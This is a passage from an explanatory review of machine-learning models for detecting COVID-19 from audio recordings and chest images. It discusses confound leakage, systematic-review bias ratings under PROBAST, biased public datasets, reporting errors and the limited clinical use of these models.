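*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows how using regression to remove a confounder can instead reveal it. With a yes-or-no confounder, the regression subtracts each group's average from that group's values. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and its average is 0.50 among people with symptoms and 0.51 among people without. After the subtraction, the values are −0.50 or 0.50 for people with symptoms and −0.51 or 0.49 for people without. The original feature was almost unrelated to symptoms,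 but the new values identify exactly who had them. A decision tree, which splits data at precise thresholds, can use the difference. In the UK data, symptom status alone would give an AUC of about 0.85, and researchers might believe they had removed its effect.

Continuous features can leak too if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks. Hamdan and colleagues tested this on speech recordings from 126 people, half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Each recording had 6,016 features. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.71 on the original features. The AUC rose to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score.

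To check whether the regression had raised the AUC by removing noise from a real signal, the researchers shuffled each feature among the participants, which destroyed any relationship with ADHD, and then regressed out depression again. The AUC was still 0.84, so most of the score came from the correction. Depression and ADHD had a correlation of 0.61, similar to the 0.66 between symptoms and infection in the UK study, which suggests that correcting for symptoms could also inflate the scores of COVID-19 audio models.

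The leakage appeared with decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Hamdan and colleagues found no evidence of it with linear models, though they do not rule it out. They recommend comparing scores with and without the correction and repeating the shuffling test, but know of no procedure that can prove leakage is absent.

Matching avoids this problem because it leaves the recordings unchanged. Hamdan and colleagues warn of other risks, including heavy data loss and scores that rise because matching drops the people who are hardest to classify. The second risk seems small in the UK study because matching there removed mostly uninfected people without symptoms, who were the easiest to classify.

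### Re-analyses from 2026

Later models have not clearly improved on the matched result. Using the UK data, He and colleagues tested three existing audio networks, two of them built for health sounds. The networks' AUCs on matched participants were 0.54, 0.54 and 0.58, about the same as Coppock and colleagues had found for coughs.

Papers continue to report high scores on the unmatched data. In *RespiraMFM*, Siam, Feng and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.910 on a UK test set of 11,121 people, the same size as the designed test set. Their model passes a recording and a written description of the person's symptoms to a language model. Pigoli and colleagues' simple classifier had already scored 0.89 on the designed test set without any audio. The two models may not have used the same personal details, but the comparison suggests that the recordings contributed little.

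Siam and colleagues' method includes a step that trains the system to match each recording with the description of the person recorded. To test whether this step teaches a model anything about the disease, He and colleagues trained one version on the correct pairs and another on pairs in which each recording came with the description of a different person with the same infection status and sex. If the correct descriptions helped the model learn what COVID-19 sounds like, the first version should have done better on matched participants.

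Correct pairing made it easier to find the right description for a recording. It changed the AUC for infection by less than 0.002 with two of the networks and by 0.013 with the third, and all three confidence intervals included zero. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysis on the Cambridge recordings, Coswara and a tuberculosis dataset, and again found no clear gain or loss. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit, up to about 0.03 for the third network on the UK data.

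## What reviews of the published studies found

Researchers have retested only a small share of the published COVID-19 models on new data, but reviewers have assessed far more by reading the papers and rating each one against a checklist.

### Roberts and colleagues' review of imaging studies

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues looked for every paper and preprint from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. According to the 2021 journal version, they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and included 62 after a quality check. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

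The reviewers excluded most of the 415 papers because of poor documentation, not because they had found bias. According to the 2020 preprint, which includes 61 papers instead of 62, teams of two checked whether each paper described its method well enough for others to reproduce it. Deep-learning papers had to meet eight items from CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. Papers on traditional models, which mostly use measured features of an image such as texture, needed at least 6 of the 36 points on the Radiomic Quality Score.

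Of the 254 deep-learning papers that reached this check, 215 failed. Failures included not properly explaining how the researchers chose the final model (132 papers), prepared the images (125) or trained the network (105). Just over half of the 215 missed at least three of the eight items.

The reviewers applied the check strictly. They ignored details that appeared only in a paper's online code, and they excluded some papers from leading journals, including *Radiology* and *Cell*. They stress that they were not judging the quality of the excluded papers. They did not rate those papers for bias, so their verdict covers only the models that passed the check. HealthExec, a trade news site, went further and wrote that, in the reviewers' view, the flaws made "the entire body of research" moot.

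Even the well-documented papers had serious weaknesses. Of the 61 in the preprint, 47 tested their model only on data from the same sources as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of these the researchers unknowingly used a collection that contained both training datasets. Sixteen papers used the Guangzhou children as controls. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups, and 23 gave no confidence intervals.

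Most papers also reported sensitivity and specificity without stating the threshold. Roberts and colleagues expected researchers to set it on the validation data. Picking the threshold that works best on the test set instead gives better figures than the model would achieve on new patients.

### How PROBAST rates a study

Roberts and colleagues rated the papers with PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), which Wolff and co-authors published in 2019. It has 20 questions in four domains. *Machine Learning in Predicting Tooth Loss*, a dentistry review, lists the number of questions in each domain. The examples in the table come from the flaws Roberts and colleagues describe.

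| Domain | Questions | Example of a flaw in a COVID-19 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | The infected patients are adults and the controls are children |
| Predictors | 3 | The person who measured the image features already knew the diagnosis |
| Outcome | 6 | Doctors based the diagnosis on the same image that the model uses |
| Analysis | 9 | The test relies on a single held-out set with few COVID-19 images |

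Reviewers use the answers to rate each of the four domains as high, low or unclear risk. According to *Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction*, a study's overall risk is high if any domain is high, low if all four are low, and unclear otherwise.

This rule makes a high overall rating very common. If each of the four domains had an independent 40% chance of a high rating, 87% of studies (1 − 0.6⁴) would be at high risk overall. When a review rates every model in a field at high risk, readers can therefore conclude that each study had at least one serious weakness, but they cannot tell the worst studies from the better ones from that rating alone.

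PROBAST is also poorly suited to neural networks. Its questions about predictors suit models that use a short list of measurements, such as age and temperature. A network extracts its own features from the image, and Roberts and colleagues concluded that they could not judge these for bias. Reviewers normally decide whether a study had enough participants by comparing the number of cases with the number of predictors, which makes little sense for a network with millions of weights. For such models, Roberts and colleagues instead rated fewer than 500 COVID-19 training images as high risk on that question and more than 2,000 as low risk.

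### Two sets of ratings compared

In *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19*, Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues (2021) applied PROBAST to 44 imaging studies published up to 24 May 2020, 40 of them about diagnosis. They did not first exclude papers for poor documentation. The table compares their ratings with those in the preprint by Roberts and colleagues. Its count of unclear studies includes one that Montazeri and colleagues rated "some concern".

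| Domain | Roberts and colleagues, 61 papers | Montazeri and colleagues, 44 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 high, 10 unclear, 6 low | 19 high, 19 unclear, 6 low |
| Predictors | 4 high, 38 unclear, 19 low | 19 high, 15 unclear, 10 low |
| Outcome | 11 high, 26 unclear, 24 low | 21 high, 9 unclear, 14 low |
| Analysis | 51 high or unclear, 10 low | 36 high, 7 unclear, 1 low |

The two teams agree that hardly any study chose its participants well. When Roberts and colleagues rated a study's choice of participants as having a high risk of bias, it was usually for one of three reasons: anyone could contribute images to the public dataset, the researchers had not explained which images they left out, or the infected and control groups differed greatly in age or other traits.

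The reviews disagree most about predictors. Montazeri and colleagues rated 19 studies at high risk of bias in that category, partly because PCR misses some infections, so some images may be mislabeled. Other reviewers would probably count that as a problem with the outcome. Two teams using the same tool can therefore rate the same kind of flaw differently.

Montazeri and colleagues write that all 44 studies were at high risk overall, but their table lists three as unclear. One of those three was rated high in two domains, so it should be high overall under the PROBAST rule. Another study, which they rated high overall, had no high domain and should be unclear. Applying the rule to their domain ratings therefore still gives 41 high, three unclear and none low. They recommended against using any of the models in practice, although they described the models' performance as excellent.

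### The living review in the *BMJ*

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed models of every kind, including those based on symptoms or blood tests. It is a living review, meaning the team repeats the search and updates the results. For the version with searches up to 7 April 2020, they screened 4,909 titles and included 51 studies with 66 models. Forty-seven of the models were for diagnosis, and 34 of those diagnostic models were based on medical images.

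Reported C indices for the diagnostic models ranged from 0.65 to more than 0.99 (for a yes-or-no outcome, the C index is the same as the AUC). But Wynants and colleagues rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use, mainly because of unrepresentative control patients, a high risk of overfitting, and vague reporting.

One imaging model shows why the reviewers worried about controls. Its developers reported a C index of 0.996 on external data, but the infected patients in that test came from China and the controls from the United States. A network that distinguished between the two countries' scanners could have produced the same result.

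A later version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, with searches up to 1 July 2020, covers 232 models. Of these, 118 are for diagnosis, and 75 of the diagnostic models use images. *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis*, a note on this version, reports that quality was gradually improving but that all the models were still at high or unclear risk of bias. It describes two as promising, a diagnostic model by Jehi and co-authors and the 4C Mortality Score, neither of which uses chest images.

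The final version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which the *BMJ* accepted in July 2022, covered 731 models in total, up from earlier versions, but the number of diagnostic imaging models was still 75. The reviewers had focused on prognosis after the summer of 2020, once PCR tests were widely available. Their assessment of imaging models therefore dates from mid-2020 and doesn't show whether later ones were better.

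The three reviews' findings are not independent, because all three searched the literature from the spring of 2020 and probably rated many of the same papers.

### The datasets behind 201 X-ray papers

In a 2021 review, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues rated datasets instead of models, reasoning that nobody can assess a model for bias without knowing who was in its data. They searched for datasets directly and also searched PubMed and two preprint servers for papers published between January 2020 and March 2021, listing every X-ray dataset the papers mentioned.

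To qualify for a detailed assessment, a dataset had to contain real COVID-19 cases, include information about the patients, and follow a single collection procedure. These conditions excluded remix datasets and collections of case reports. Only nine of more than a hundred datasets qualified, including BIMCV-COVID19+ from Spain, BrixIA from Italy and RICORD, which has images from four countries.

The nine datasets that qualified could still be biased. Six recorded the patients' ages, and only two recorded their other illnesses. Three listed possible limitations. Actualmed, which is also part of COVIDx, qualified although it gives neither age nor sex.

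The team then tallied the datasets used in 201 peer-reviewed papers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many papers combined several kinds of data.

| Kind of dataset | Share of the 201 papers |
|---|---|
| Collections of published cases | 70% |
| Archives from before the pandemic | 60% |
| Remix datasets | About a third |
| Private hospital data | 17% |

The Cohen collection appeared in 68% of the papers. The Guangzhou children's X-rays were the most common of the older archives, and the COVID-19 Radiography Database and COVIDx were the most common remixes. Doctors had picked interesting cases to publish because they wanted to teach other radiologists, so a model's score on these images is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary patients.

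Researchers rarely used the nine assessable datasets. Only Actualmed, the least documented of them, appeared in more than two papers. This is partly because none of the nine appeared in any of the papers before November 2020, and researchers had only a few months after that to adopt them. A count made today might show wider use.

Some researchers also used overlapping datasets without noticing. Gomes and co-authors, for example, trained a model on the Cohen collection and validated it on X-rays from Hannover, all of which were already in that collection.

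### A count of audio papers

There is less evidence on audio models. While preparing the UK audio study, Coppock and colleagues counted 93 papers, published as of July 2022, that reported evidence that COVID-19 can be detected from audio. In 75 of them (81%) the AUC or F1 score was above 0.75, and in 44 (47%) it was above 0.90.

The count uses the results researchers reported, without rating the studies for bias, and it combines F1 scores and AUCs, which are not equivalent. An F1 score depends on the proportion of people in the test set who are infected. If 60% are infected, a program that labels everyone as infected has a precision of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75 but an AUC of only 0.5. Some of the 75 papers may therefore have reached the threshold with a weak model and an unbalanced test set.

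The UK team's own model would have been among the 75 on a random split, but its AUC fell well below 0.75 after matching. This suggests that matching would lower many of the 75 scores, but it doesn't show by how much for any one of them.

### What a bias rating leaves out

Reviewers use PROBAST to judge a study's risk of bias. If all the controls were children, a reviewer knows that the network could have used age to predict the label, but not whether it did or how much this raised its score. To find that out, someone has to rerun the model on better data, as Malik did with X-rays of adults. Reviewers seldom do this. Roberts, Montazeri, Wynants and their colleagues all relied on what researchers had reported, and none of them counted duplicate images, although Roberts and colleagues thought duplicates across the public collections were highly likely.

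Rerunning the models would often have been hard. Only 13 of the 61 papers reviewed in the preprint by Roberts and colleagues came with code. Many of the datasets were public, but their contents changed over time. The reviewers therefore advised researchers to save a copy of the version they used and to publish the exact split into training, validation and test data. Another team could then check the split for duplicates and shared patients.

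A high risk-of-bias rating does not mean that a model's score was too high. Flaws usually raise scores, but when Han and colleagues used only young people as negatives, their model's AUC fell. Label errors also tend to lower scores.

A model with a poor rating can still be useful. Roberts and colleagues rated a study's analysis unclear at best if it had fewer than 500 COVID-19 training images. The Henry Ford model, trained on 100 patients, would probably have fallen below that limit. Yet its AUC hardly changed on outside datasets, while the AUC of the model trained on far more images from COVIDx fell sharply.

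### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still combine the same public collections. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026), the study from Adan Hospital in Kuwait described earlier, merged four overlapping collections, all hosted on Kaggle.

The team avoided several of the mistakes the reviewers had described. They left out children's X-rays, prepared all images the same way before merging them, reported confidence intervals, and tested the model on 320 X-rays from their own hospital and nearby clinics.

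The researchers looked for duplicates only by comparing file names and other metadata, which can miss altered copies, and they could not guarantee that all the data were split by patient. They planned tests for shortcuts, such as hiding markers and everything outside the lungs, but had not run them.

The model's accuracy was 96.8% on 847 public images and 93.7% on the hospital images. It dropped much less than the accuracy of the COVIDx models did in Leeds, but the hospital test was probably easier than real use. The team selected the 320 hospital X-rays from about 1,000 and excluded patients with uncertain diagnoses or mixed infections. The normal class contained only people whose X-ray report was negative.

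The model detected 84 of the 89 hospital patients with COVID-19, or 94%. Dhont and colleagues had estimated that networks of this kind would detect less than 70%, because many infected people have no visible signs of disease. The patients in Kuwait may have been sicker, or the model may have used another difference between the groups. The team did not compare results by beam direction or between portable and fixed machines, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

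Doctors had diagnosed some cases of other viral pneumonias partly from the X-ray. Under PROBAST, this would be a flaw in the outcome, and the researchers acknowledge that it may make their labels circular.

The team also checked the model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match what actually happens, as Roberts and colleagues had recommended. The published Brier score for COVID-19, however, is inconsistent with the published number of missed cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value, 1 or 0. On the 847 public images, the model missed 16 COVID-19 cases. A model that picks another class must have given COVID-19 a probability of 0.5 or less, so each miss adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared differences. The Brier score therefore cannot be below 16 × 0.25 / 847, or 0.0047, yet the published figure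 is 0.0008. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, even though the team followed a reporting guideline.

Other recent work is similarly mixed. The 2026 study that merged CT scans from three archives split its data by patient, but the audio models that Islam and co-authors published in 2025 did little better than guessing on data from outside their own dataset. These papers are too few to show a trend, but some teams have adopted better practices, such as external testing, while reliance on the 2020 datasets continues.

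### Old results in new reviews

Rating a paper as at high risk of bias does not change the paper, so researchers can go on citing its original score. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (Caliman Sturdza, Filip and colleagues, 2025) is a narrative review of work from 2020 to 2024, and its methods, as described, do not include a rating for bias.

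The reviews list many accuracies above 90%, including 98% for a network on a dataset of 50 COVID-19 and 50 normal X-rays, and 99.5% for a combination of five networks. They describe COVID-Net as "proven effective in detecting COVID-19" on X-rays, with an accuracy above 90%. A retrained version of COVID-Net correctly classified only 44% of the X-rays from Leeds.

Caliman Sturdza and colleagues warn that very high scores tend to come from small, uniform test sets. They cite 92% accuracy on 89,000 CT scans as a more conservative result. A larger test set makes a score more precise but does not remove a shortcut that all the images share. The researchers conclude that the systems have strong potential for clinical use but still need broader validation and regulatory approval.

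### Clinical use

Hospitals have adopted AI for chest X-rays more slowly than many people expected. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to obstacles including poor performance at new institutions, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, and the work of connecting software to hospital systems.

The successes the reviews describe are for tasks other than detecting COVID-19. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an algorithm that detects a collapsed lung on portable X-rays. In one trial, software that sorted X-rays by urgency cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. Errors in sorting are less serious than errors in diagnosis because a radiologist still reads every image, so a sorting error delays the report but does not determine the diagnosis.

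The evidence that hospitals used COVID-19 models is weak. The Allen School reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but not whether any of them used it on patients. Installation would not show that the model worked, either. That would take a prospective study, in which a hospital runs the model on new patients as they arrive and compares its answers with their test results. None of the 24 traditional machine-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues included in their review reported such a study.
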